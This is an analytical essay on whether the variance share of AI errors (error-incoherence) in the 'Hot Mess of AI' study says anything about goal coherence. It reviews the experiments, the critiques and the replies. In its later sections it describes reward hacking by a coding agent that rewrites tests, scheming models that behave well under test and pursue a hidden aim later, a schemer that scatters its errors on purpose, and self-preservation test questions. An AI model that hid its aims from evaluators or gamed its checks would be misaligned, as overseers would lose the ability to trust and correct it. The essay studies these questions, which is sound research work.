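# What the variance share of AI errors says about goal coherence

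## Bias, variance and goal coherence: the background

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, often give different results when they repeat the same task. When several results are wrong, the errors may be the same or different. This difference matters to people who work on AI safety because one of their main worries is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal that its makers never intended. A capable system might pursue such a goal well. If an AI fails differently each time, does that show that it has no stable wrong goal?

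*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office software, has a small example of both patterns, failure that repeats and failure that comes and goes. Each model made three runs at an expense-reimbursement task, where a run is one complete attempt by a fixed AI system at a fixed task. Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, while Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Doubao's repeated failure isn't enough to conclude that it wanted something other than a correct reimbursement, since it may just have lacked a skill. It is less clear what to conclude about Qwen.

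Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed, in a footnote to a blog post, that bias and variance correspond to two kinds of danger. Errors that repeat (bias) would come from an AI reliably pursuing a goal other than the intended one, and errors that scatter (variance) from an AI pursuing no consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by fellows and staff of the AI company Anthropic. They predicted from their results that future AI will be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

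### Why one system gives different outcomes

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which should make every run identical.

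In practice, some variation remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it mostly to the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, so the same question can get different answers at busy and quiet times.

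An agent takes many steps, using tools such as a search function or a code editor, so a small early difference between runs can grow into a different plan. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 reported problems from real software projects. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. At temperature 0, one agent that used the model Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent of the problems across ten evaluations with identical settings. Tools can also add variation, for instance through timing. To remove that source, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, and the runs still differed.

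Experimenters also add variation on purpose. For their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues put ten different sets of worked examples before each question and ran the model three times with each set, for 30 runs per question. The variance they measured on those tests therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as random sampling.

### Splitting the error in two

Measuring error requires a target, the outcome that counts as correct. For a single evaluation item (a question, unit test or task) with a numerical outcome, let y be the outcome of one run, t the target and m the average outcome over all runs. Squared bias is (m − t)², the squared distance between the average outcome and the target. Variance is the average of (y − m)² over all runs, which measures how widely the outcomes spread around their own average.

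The two add up to the average squared error. To see why, split the distance from a run to the target at the point m:

y − t = (y − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(y − t)² = (y − m)² + 2(y − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average over the runs. The factor (m − t) is the same for every run, and the deviations (y − m) average to zero because m is the mean of the y's. The middle term therefore vanishes, which leaves

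error = variance + squared bias

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and five runs give 104, 106, 108, 110 and 112. Their mean is 108.

| Run | Answer | Squared distance from the target, 100 | Squared distance from the mean, 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 106 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 108 | 64 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 100 | 4 |
| 5 | 112 | 144 | 16 |
| Average | 108 | 72 | 8 |

The squared bias is 8², or 64, and the variance is 8, which add up to the error of 72. Most of this system's error is consistent, because it overshoots every time by slightly different amounts.

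The same algebra works when an outcome is a list of numbers. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues record which unit tests (small automatic checks) a program passes as a list of ones and zeros, and the target is all ones. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly use another scoring rule, which also splits into two parts. Textbook versions of the decomposition add a third term for noise in the target itself. Hägele and colleagues set this term to zero, which assumes the answer key is correct. Where the key is wrong, a system that always gives the right answer will look biased.

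### One trained model, many runs

The bias-variance decomposition is much older than language models, and its classical form measures variation across training sets. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, average over all the training sets of a given size that a learner might have received, so variance is large when a different sample of data would have produced a noticeably different predictor. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, also treat the training sample as the source of randomness. Hägele and colleagues explicitly depart from this set-up. In their tests of existing language models, they take one trained model and, without further training, average over its runs.

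The same formula applies when we average over the runs of one model instead of over trainings, but the result means something different for goals. Suppose a company trains a model ten times and gets ten models, each of which pursues a different wrong aim with perfect consistency. Much of the error is variance if we average over trainings, but all of it is bias if we average over the runs of any one model. The second calculation is the relevant one for somebody using a particular model, and it is the one discussed here. Lessons about the classical trade-off, such as that more flexible learners have less bias and more variance, therefore don't carry over automatically.

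### From a sum to a share

A variance share is any statistic that gives one source of variation as a fraction of a total. The best-known is probably heritability, the fraction of a trait's variance in a population that goes with genetic differences in that population. Hägele and colleagues' variance share is error-incoherence. They add up the variance over all the items in a set, add up the error over the same items, and divide:

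error-incoherence = (sum of the variances) / (sum of the errors)

The share lies between 0 and 1, and is undefined if there is no error. At 0, the system's errors are the same every time. At 1, the average outcome on every item equals the target, and all the error is scatter around it. The five answers above give 8/72, or about 0.11. The share depends on the target as well as on the system's behaviour. If the right answer had been 108, the same five answers would have given a share of 1, because the variance would still be 8 but the bias would be zero.

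Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise even when squared bias and variance both fall. Suppose an improved system answers the same question with 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103. The mean is now 101, so the squared bias falls from 64 to 1. The variance falls from 8 to 2. The total error therefore falls from 72 to 3, while error-incoherence rises from 0.11 to 0.67.

Pass-or-fail outcomes behave the same way. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, with 1 as the target. A system that passes a unit test in five runs out of ten has an average outcome of 0.5, a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its variance share is 0.5. A better system that passes nine times out of ten has a squared bias of 0.01, a variance of 0.09 and a share of 0.9. It fails one-fifth as often, but its share, the "incoherence" measure, is nearly twice as high. The share rises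 whenever squared bias shrinks by a larger factor than variance.

Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can have a lower error and a higher error-incoherence. They count this as an advantage because it lets them compare models of different ability. In a summary for a wider audience, they explain that they care mainly about what errors look like and less about how often they occur. That is a reasonable thing to want to know, but a system that is "more incoherent" in their sense can still make fewer errors, show less scatter and be more dependable.

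### Three things called coherence

The step from this fraction to goals runs through the word coherence, which people use for at least three different properties.

Cross-run consistency is how similar the outcomes of separate runs on the same item are. On a scale from 0 to 1, Yagubyan found that tool-using agents averaged 0.87 for which tools they called and in what order, but only 0.69 for the details they passed to those tools. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question 20 times and had a second model sort the replies into incompatible positions. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while a version further trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities across its replies. Error-incoherence also measures variation across runs, but it requires a target because it divides that variation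 by the error.

Within-run consistency is how well the steps of a single run fit together, such as whether an agent that renames a file at step 3 still uses the new name at step 40. Graham and colleagues note that much of the literature uses "coherence" to mean something close to this, namely whether one response is intelligible and free of obvious confusion. Within-run consistency can be high while cross-run consistency is low. For example, five runs might each reason consistently but reach five different answers.

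Goal coherence is how far a system's behaviour serves a stable aim across time, runs and changed circumstances. It is the concern behind the worry about misalignment, and the subject of Sohl-Dickstein's original question. His post reported a small survey in which some researchers ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The coherence question was partly about how well an entity's behaviour looks like "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", which means getting as much as possible of one unchanging thing. The researchers agreed fairly well about intelligence but much less about coherence, which made Sohl-Dickstein suspicious of what the coherence question had measured.

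A system can have a coherent goal without behaving consistently across runs, and the reverse is also possible. A broken program that prints the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly consistent, but nobody would say it has a goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post from February 2026, uses much the same example. A commuter who takes a different route to the same office every morning always has the same goal. An observer would record a lot of variance if they scored the routes, but none if they scored where the commuter ended up.

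Examples from language models are less clear-cut. In Yagubyan's runs, agents that varied more in which tools they used and in what order failed more often, but variation in the details they passed to the tools had no significant relation to whether they completed the task. Graham and colleagues argue that even a perfectly coherent model will vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when the model is indifferent between the options. They cite an experiment that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers later added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison, so some of the original variation may have come from having no preference.

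Researchers have used "incoherence" in opposite senses. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of whether models' probability judgments obey the rules of probability, reserves the word for the part of an inconsistency that persists however the question is worded. It treats the rest as noise, so a noisy model can still be coherent. Hägele and colleagues at first used "incoherence" for the share of error due to variance, and the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still does. One of them, replying to the critical post, agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

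Renaming the fraction doesn't change the argument about goals. A system that aimed at one wrong outcome and reached it in every run would have squared bias and no variance, provided that the test recorded that outcome. Nobody disputes this, but people do dispute whether a large variance share shows that a system has no stable wrong goal, and so whether consistency across runs is evidence about goal coherence.

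## The case that the variance share shows how AI will fail

The argument that scattered errors are evidence against a stable wrong goal began as a doubt about the usual story of how misaligned AI leads to disaster. In Sohl-Dickstein's summary of that story, developers build machines as intelligent as the smartest people, and then far more intelligent ones. Those machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their training gave them. If the goal is even slightly wrong, they do terrible things in pursuit of it, such as overthrowing governments, because power helps with almost any goal.

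### The hot mess theory

To be extremely effective at one goal, a machine has to be intelligent and consistently direct its intelligence at that goal. Sohl-Dickstein called this consistency supercoherence, meaning behaviour more coherent than that of any person or human institution, and he doubted that it comes with intelligence.

His doubts came partly from observation. People seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals, change them and sabotage themselves. When the language models of 2023 misbehaved, they almost never seemed to be pursuing some other clear goal. Their behavior was usually ill-conceived, and it changed with the wording of the prompt or the random seed. He also argued that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and that it should get harder to satisfy as the system gets more complex.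 He therefore proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence".

To test this theory, Sohl-Dickstein surveyed 14 acquaintances, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. He counted them as 15 subjects because one took two roles. Four subjects listed 60 entities, five sorted the list by intelligence and six others sorted it by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entities with higher average ranks for intelligence had lower average ranks for coherence. At the same judged intelligence, AI models were judged far less coherent than living creatures.

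These are the opinions of eleven people with similar backgrounds, and Sohl-Dickstein presented them as a pilot study. He also suggested that they could mislead because people may find it harder to follow the plans of a smarter creature, so a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look more erratic. Even if the theory is right, a smarter system might be less coherent but more effective if its raw ability grows faster than its coherence shrinks.

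He wanted later work to replace opinions with measurements, such as how much an AI's performance changes with the random seed or with small changes to the task. Three years later, he and other researchers made similar measurements.

### The 2026 experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. All are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The tests were exam questions, programming tasks and questions about the model's own behaviour.

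| Test | One item | Target | Runs per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | A graduate-level science question with several options | The correct option | 30 |
| MMLU | An exam question with several options (5,700 questions, 100 per subject) | The correct option | 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | One of 500 reported problems in real software | Every unit test passes | 30 |
| Model-written safety questions | A question about, for example, self-preservation or accepting changes to the model's objectives | The answer labelled as aligned | 30 |

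For the programming tasks, each model worked in a bare command-line environment with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per task. To check that 30 runs were enough, the researchers collected 100 runs per question from o3-mini on GPQA and repeatedly resampled them. The average bias and variance over the whole test stabilized at around 30 runs, but the values for individual questions did not, so the variance share is more reliable for a whole test than for one question.

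The researchers also addressed a simple explanation for scatter. A model that gives two options equal probability, but has to name one, will name different ones on different runs. For their main multiple-choice results with Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models, they therefore asked for a probability for every option, so that a model could answer "50–50" each time. The patterns were much the same as with single-letter answers.

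### Longer reasoning goes with more scatter

The most consistent finding by Hägele and colleagues is that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, for every model and on every kind of test. They grouped questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average and calculated error-incoherence for each group. On SWE-bench they grouped tasks by the number of actions an agent took, and grouping by tokens gave similar results. On GPQA, both squared bias and variance were larger for questions with longer reasoning, but variance grew faster, so its share of the error rose.

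The safety questions gave noisier results. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run of a question about its own disconnection, but the researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable. Their plots of the multiple-choice safety questions also leave out the question sets with no noticeable trend, so the finding is weaker here than on science or programming. In another version, they removed the options, converted each free-form answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how widely those lists spread. The spread generally increased with the length of the reasoning. This version has no target answer, so it measures only variance, not the share of error due to variance.

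Models reason longer on harder questions, so comparing different questions can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. One critic, in *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, thinks the experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined. But Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. They split each GPQA question's runs at the median length, so the longer and shorter halves covered the same questions. The longer runs differed little in accuracy but had much higher error-incoherence. When the researchers split the SWE-bench runs by number of actions, they again found a small difference in score and a large difference in error-incoherence.

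This comparison is probably the best evidence in the paper. It shows that a model's runs with unusually long reasoning are less alike in their errors than its shorter runs on the same questions. Error-incoherence can rise merely because total error falls, but accuracy hardly changed here, so that doesn't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter, since a run may become long because it has already gone wrong.

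### Larger models give a mixed picture

The hot mess theory was about intelligence, so its most direct test is whether the variance share rises as models get larger and more capable. The researchers tested this on families of models that come in several sizes. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reasoned about them (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), and treated the groups with the longest reasoning as the hardest.

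Larger Qwen3 models had lower squared bias and lower variance on every group of questions. Squared bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.3 on both kinds of question, which gives a variance share of 0.5. A larger model cuts squared bias to 0.1 on both, but it cuts variance to 0.05 on easy questions and only to 0.2 on hard ones. The larger model has less total error on both kinds of question, but its variance share falls to about 0.33 on easy questions and rises to about 0.67 on hard ones.

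Qwen3 showed this pattern on GPQA too, but other families followed it less clearly. On MMLU, the share for Google's Gemma 3 fell with size on most groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest, while the share for Meta's Llama 3 didn't rise even on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent and conclude only that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence. They also found that reasoning length predicts the share better than model size does.

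In a reply to the critical post, one of the researchers counted three settings that compare intelligence with error-incoherence. Two of them, a small synthetic experiment and the 2023 survey, show a clear positive relation, and the third, language models, shows mixed results. The survey is a doubtful inclusion. Hägele and colleagues inverted its coherence rankings and labelled the result error-incoherence, but the people who did the ranking had been asked about goals and self-undermining behaviour, not about how an entity's errors vary between attempts.

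Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw multiple-choice data using four other measures, including how often two runs on the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three families, even on the hardest fifth of MMLU. So the larger models contradicted themselves less, although variance made up more of the remaining error in two of the families. These findings are compatible, but only the second favours the hot mess theory, and only if the composition of errors matters more than their number.

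### Reasoning budgets and ensembles

The results don't support making models think less to reduce scatter, even if longer thinking goes with more of it. Commercial models have a setting for how much reasoning they may do, which is low, medium or high for OpenAI's models and a limit of between about 1,000 and 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. On GPQA, raising this budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between a model's naturally long and short runs.

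Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps because it lets a model notice a mistake and go back. They looked for signs of this by counting the word "Wait" in Qwen3's reasoning, where it often marks a change of mind. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and rose with it on MMLU, so the explanation is still a guess.

Ensembling, which means averaging the outputs of several runs into one answer, has a more predictable effect. The researchers collected 320 runs of o4-mini on every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 runs. They then compared ten such groups with one another. If B is the squared bias of single runs and V their variance, averaging E independent runs leaves B as it is and divides V by E:

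share after averaging = (V/E) / (B + V/E)

If a system has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, its variance share is 0.5 for single runs. Averaging 32 runs cuts the variance to about 0.008 and the share to about 0.03. In measurements on o4-mini, variance also fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs averaged.

Averaging a model's answers reduces scattered errors but not repeated ones. If a model gave the same wrong answer because it was pursuing a wrong goal, averaging 32 attempts would still give that answer. Averaging works better for tests than for agents that act in the world, because an agent that has deleted a database can't go back to the start and try again. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to reduce scatter too, but they see the difficulty of undoing actions as a reason to expect a good deal of it to remain.

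### A model trained to imitate an optimizer

Exam questions do little to test the fear that an AI will learn to pursue a goal very effectively before it learns the right goal. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Hägele and colleagues built a miniature one to see whether it would first learn the right objective or the ability to pursue an objective reliably.

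They began with a mathematical function that has a single lowest point:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and A sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. The function is like a four-dimensional bowl that curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. A simple hand-written program finds the bottom by taking small steps of fixed length in the direction of steepest descent. The researchers ran this program from 20,000 random starting points for 4,096 steps each and recorded the current position and next move at every step, which produced roughly 80 million examples.

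They wrote the numbers out as digits, so that a model could predict a move by predicting the next token, as a language model does. They used these examples to train transformers (the kind of neural network that language models use) with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. The transformers learned only to copy the program's moves, without being given the function or told to find its lowest point.

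For the test, each transformer had to find its own way. It predicted a move, the software added that move to the current position, and the transformer predicted the next move from there, for 2,048 steps. A small mistake therefore affected everything that followed. The researchers did this from 4,096 starting points and recorded where each path ended. Squared bias is the squared distance from the average end point to the lowest point, and variance is the spread of the end points around their average. (The software always chose the likeliest token, so the variation here comes from the starting points and not from repeated runs.)

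Error-incoherence rose with path length for transformers of every size. The smaller ones levelled off at a lower share because they eventually lost the right path and got stuck. Squared bias and variance both fell as the transformers got larger, but squared bias fell much faster.

Hägele and colleagues interpret this as learning the right objective first. If a system's paths end all around the lowest point, and their average lies close to it, the system seems to be aiming at the right place and missing in different directions. If the paths ended close together but somewhere else, the system would look like a skilled optimizer of the wrong function, which is how a dangerous mesa-optimizer would look. As the transformers grew, their remaining error looked more and more like scatter around the right place.

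Everyone can agree on what the objective was in this experiment, which is a strength but also its main weakness as evidence about misalignment. Every training example came from a program heading for the right point, so there was little in the training to give a transformer a different aim. The result is better evidence of how imitation of a good optimizer improves with size than of what happens when training leaves the goal open.

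### Newer models

The researchers did this work in the summer of 2025, when Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 were at the frontier. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and nobody seems to have published a repetition of the whole study on any of them. Other researchers have measured related things, with mixed results.

Graham and colleagues ran their test for incompatible answers on 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The test's 175 short questions have a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. The models took the equivalent of 1.06 different positions per question on average, which is very little scatter. But the researchers turned reasoning off for most of the newer models and gave them no tools, so the test provides almost no evidence about long reasoning and long tasks,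 where Hägele and colleagues found the variance share to be highest.

On long tasks, newer agents still give different results from run to run. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested agents on scientific software and found that 28.0 per cent of agent-task pairs included both a success and a failure within three attempts. Gemini had mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks, while Astra had them on only eight.

Newer agents can also fail in the same way every time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 8,000 runs by models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found 61 pairings of a model with a hard task in which the model used at most two different sequences of actions across its runs. Automatic marking counted 52 of these pairings as wrong, and in roughly 70 per cent of those the agent had really settled on a wrong answer. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a study of AI agents that do research, proposes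 that variation is greatest at the edge of an agent's ability and that far beyond it every run fails alike. If that is right, it could explain these repeated failures, and the link between harder tasks and scattered failure would hold only up to a point.

### From scattered failures to goals

None of these measurements involves a goal, so the case needs an argument that connects them to goals. Imagine a capable agent that wants a company's money in a particular account. Obstacles will differ between runs, and so will the agent's route around them, but the money should end up in the same place. If its makers wanted the money somewhere else, the error is squared bias. A capable system with a fixed wrong goal should therefore fail consistently, so scattered failures make competent pursuit of such a goal a less likely explanation.

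Scattered failures make a wrong goal less likely, but how much less depends on how often a system with a wrong goal would produce them anyway. Suppose a capable system with a wrong goal would show mostly scattered failures one time in ten, and a system that merely makes mistakes would show them six times in ten. Seeing scattered failures then multiplies the odds in favour of mere mistakes by six. If the system with the wrong goal would show them five times in ten, the odds change only by a factor of 1.2. Critics of the paper think the second case is closer to the truth, because an exam or a coding task may give a wrong goal no chance to affect the outcome.

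One of the researchers answered part of this criticism in a reply to the post. The critic had imagined a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias, which would count as highly "incoherent", and asked why that should reassure anybody. The researcher replied that such a model would be preferable, because when it pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would differ between copies and over time. Copies with different wrong aims would have more trouble working together than copies with the same one. The researcher also thought that an AI that hides its aims fits the framework, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers don't want.

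A commenter who defended the paper made the argument more carefully. Many people who expect misaligned superintelligence believe that capabilities generalise further than alignment. They think that training eventually produces a general ability to get things done, which keeps working in new situations, but that it only loosely determines what the system tries to do. In a well-known example, researchers trained an agent in a simple video game to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

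If that view is correct, we should expect failures in new situations to be consistent. The system would use its general ability to find the best way to serve its wrong goal, and would have no reason to act differently next time unless varying its behaviour was itself a good strategy. A system with goals unstable enough to change at random between runs would probably also lose track of its goal during a long task and undo its own earlier work. It would then fail to use the abilities that were supposed to make it dangerous.

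If capabilities don't generalise further than alignment, a powerful AI in an unfamiliar situation will more often blunder than competently pursue the wrong thing. Blunders can be random or depend on unimportant details, so there is no particular reason for them to match one another. A large variance share is therefore some evidence against the view that capabilities generalise further than alignment. The commenter was confident about the direction of this evidence but not its strength, and thought the experiments were extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems.

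I think this is the most defensible version of the inference.

 It treats the variance share as evidence about one disputed belief, where the paper's abstract moves straight to a forecast.

### Why the pattern might continue

Hägele and colleagues illustrate their forecast of industrial accidents with an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. They extrapolate from the models of 2025, arguing that the variance share of errors rises with the length of a task and that people will give more capable AIs longer tasks. Since greater size doesn't reliably lower the share, they expect the effect of longer tasks to outweigh any effect of size.

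Hägele and colleagues offer two reasons why scatter should be hard to get rid of. The first is that language models are dynamical systems. As a model generates text or takes actions, it moves through an enormous space of possible states, each of which determines what is likely to come next. Very few dynamical systems steadily reduce some fixed quantity, as an optimizer does, and the number of constraints needed to guarantee steady progress often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model will therefore act as an optimizer only if training teaches it to, and they see no reason to think that this is easier to teach than anything else.

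The objection in the critical post is that the same is true of every interesting property. Hardly any dynamical systems write grammatical English, yet language models do, because developers trained them to. One of the researchers agreed and said that was the point, since all such properties take hard work. That leaves the argument rather weak as a forecast, because developers are working very hard to make AIs that finish long and difficult tasks, and it includes no estimate of how far they will get.

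The other reason is that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. *Capable but Unreliable* offers some evidence of this in later agents.

Across the 11 model families in that 2026 study, agents gradually drifted further from the tool-use patterns of successful runs, and single early mistakes did not explain the failures. This finding assumes that differences between runs of the same agent on the same task are purely random.

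Accumulation by itself doesn't make the variance share rise, however. Suppose that each of n steps adds an independent random error with variance σ² and also a constant push of size β in one wrong direction. After n steps the variance is nσ², but the squared bias is n²β², because the pushes all add up in the same direction. The share is then

nσ² / (nσ² + n²β²) = σ² / (σ² + nβ²)

which falls as the task gets longer. For the share to rise, the constant push must be very small, or the system must correct it better than it corrects random errors, or the random errors must make one another worse. The last of these is plausible for agents, since an early difference can change everything an agent later reads and does. The measured rise with length suggests that something of this kind happened in the experiments, but not that it would happen in a system with a steady push towards a goal of its own.

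The forecast also rests on a view about evidence, which one of the researchers gave in the reply to the critical post: measured relationships between kinds of error will probably predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments will. Scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's error and its size, data or computing power, lend this view some support, because some have held from toy models up to very large ones. The same reply pointed out that AI companies try to reduce the total error of their models but put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance. If that is right, the division might follow its own trend without interference. But the scaling laws that have held up this well mostly describe total error. The trend in how error divides already differs between Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, so there isn't yet one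 law to extrapolate.

### When the training objective is wrong

The forecast of scattered failure comes with an important exception. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first part, bias_mesa, is how far the model's average behaviour is from the objective its developers trained it on. The second, bias_spec, is how far that objective is from what the developers intended. A model can have a large bias_spec even if it has fully learned the objective. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to rewrite the tests, a form of reward hacking that satisfies the objective but not the developers' intention.

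Suppose developers want the answer 100, but a mistake in their scoring rewards the answer 106. A model trained on this objective gives answers that average 108, with a variance of 8. Its bias_spec is 6 and its bias_mesa is 2, for a total bias of 8 and a squared bias of 64. The variance share is therefore 8/(64 + 8), or about 0.11. Because the two parts of the bias add before squaring, they can also offset each other. A model with an average of 104 would have a bias_mesa of −2 and a total bias of only 4.

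Now let the model become perfect at what it was trained to do.

 

It answers 106 every time, so its bias_mesa and variance are both zero. The remaining error of 36 is all squared bias, so error-incoherence is 0. Greater capability has removed the variance and left a consistent failure.

Hägele and colleagues worry about this outcome. They believe the objectives in their own tests were well specified, so their results mostly concern bias_mesa and variance. They expect bias_spec to dominate the error as capability grows if developers specify an objective badly. They therefore recommend relatively more research on reward hacking and on choosing training objectives, and relatively less on restraining a perfect optimizer with a goal nobody trained it to have.

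## The case against reading goals into the variance share

In the first version of their paper, Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail in "inconsistent ways that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". RobertM made the main criticism of this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. The detailed replies came from Sohl-Dickstein, for the researchers, and from David Johnston, the commenter who argued that scattered failures are evidence against capabilities generalising further than alignment.

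RobertM does not dispute the finding on task length and thinks the paper could honestly have reported it, but disagrees about what any such finding shows about goals.

### Inability and wrong aims

The first version of the paper describes bias, in passing, as "consistent pursuit of the wrong goal". RobertM objects that a system can repeat an error because it lacks an ability, rather than because it tends to pursue something else.

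In one experiment, transformers learned to copy an optimizer. The smaller ones got stuck, and the distance between their average end point and the target counts as squared bias. But that bias came from their poor ability to reach the target, since nothing in their training had given them a different one.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the distinction confused him. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a particular way, and a lack of ability can cause one, so he wondered whether RobertM meant "intention". He has a point about the word, since a calculator that always rounds down does have a tendency to give low answers. But errors caused by inability still differ from errors caused by a goal, and the difference shows when the system improves. A model that can't do long division and a model whose goal is to put the company's money in the wrong account both start with a large squared bias. The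 first will stop making those mistakes once it learns how to divide, while the second will get better at putting the money there.

Johnston complained that RobertM had ignored the experiment's main result, that squared bias fell faster than variance as the transformers grew. Johnston took this as evidence that models learn the right target first, but left open how strong that evidence is. However, if the small transformers' squared bias came from inability, its fall mostly shows that larger transformers are more capable. So the objection about inability succeeds, and it most weakens the one experiment meant to separate learning a goal from learning to pursue it.

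A large squared bias may have nothing to do with a wrong aim, but a very small one is evidence against a wrong aim that stays the same from run to run, provided that the aim would have affected the outcome. We can't tell from the variance share whether squared bias is large or very small, because a share of 0.9 is compatible with either.

### Consistent failure without an aim

A broken model that gives the same output to every input has no variance, so it scores as perfectly coherent. RobertM added that a rock would too. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the first example but said the measure is undefined for a rock until somebody chooses a target and a way to compare the rock's behavior to that target.

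Johnston thought the rock example missed the point because the paper is about what happens at high capability. That is a fair defence of the forecast but not of the measure. If something with no aim can have a low share, then a low share isn't enough to show that a system has an aim. Capable models also illustrate this. Some of the agents in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* settled on a wrong answer and gave it repeatedly, and the simplest explanation is that they had misunderstood the task.

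Readers had raised a similar problem in 2023, in the comments on Sohl-Dickstein's original post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. The post used a thermostat as an example of something unintelligent but extremely coherent. One commenter pointed out that a thermostat only responds to a stimulus, which looks like pursuing a goal only in a narrow set of situations. Another imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it needs water. People may rank the tree as coherent because its behaviour is simple and easy to predict, but those aren't the properties that make a misaligned AI frightening.

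### An aim that stays hidden during the test

A schemer is an AI that behaves well during testing and pursues a different aim later. RobertM wrote that the paper "basically assumes away" this possibility.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer's failures count as bias because they are consistent. He had described such a system in 2023, writing that a subtly misaligned and very coherent AI may seem cooperative until the difference between its objective and human interests becomes relevant.

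An honest model and a schemer can have the same variance share on a test. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and both models answer 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103 over five runs. Each has a squared bias of 1, a variance of 2 and a variance share of 0.67. After the test, when the schemer has a chance to achieve its goal, it produces 150 every time, so its squared bias is then 2,500 and its variance is zero.

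Sohl-Dickstein is right to classify the later outcomes as bias, and measuring them would give a variance share of 0. But nobody has measured them yet. During the test, both models have a share of 0.67, so the measurement does not change the odds between them.

This is the most serious objection, and it is sound. The worry about misalignment largely concerns capable systems that have a reason to behave well under test, and test outcomes won't reveal those systems' aims. RobertM expected both squared bias and variance to fall as models get more powerful, and had no confident view about which would fall faster. Whichever falls faster, a scheming model could look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as people were measuring it.

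Johnston answered that there are reasons to expect low variance from schemers and no such reasons for systems that just make mistakes. He wanted RobertM to say what was wrong with those reasons. One answer is that they apply only to outcomes the schemer cares about. A schemer that wants to pass a chemistry exam so that its makers will trust it will try to answer correctly, and when it fails, it will fail in the same way as any other model of its ability.

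A schemer might even scatter its errors on purpose. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a response to the 2023 post, a reader called Jakub remarked that an extremely clever and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent. This is only a possibility, but the argument above doesn't depend on it, because ordinary mistakes are enough to support the argument.

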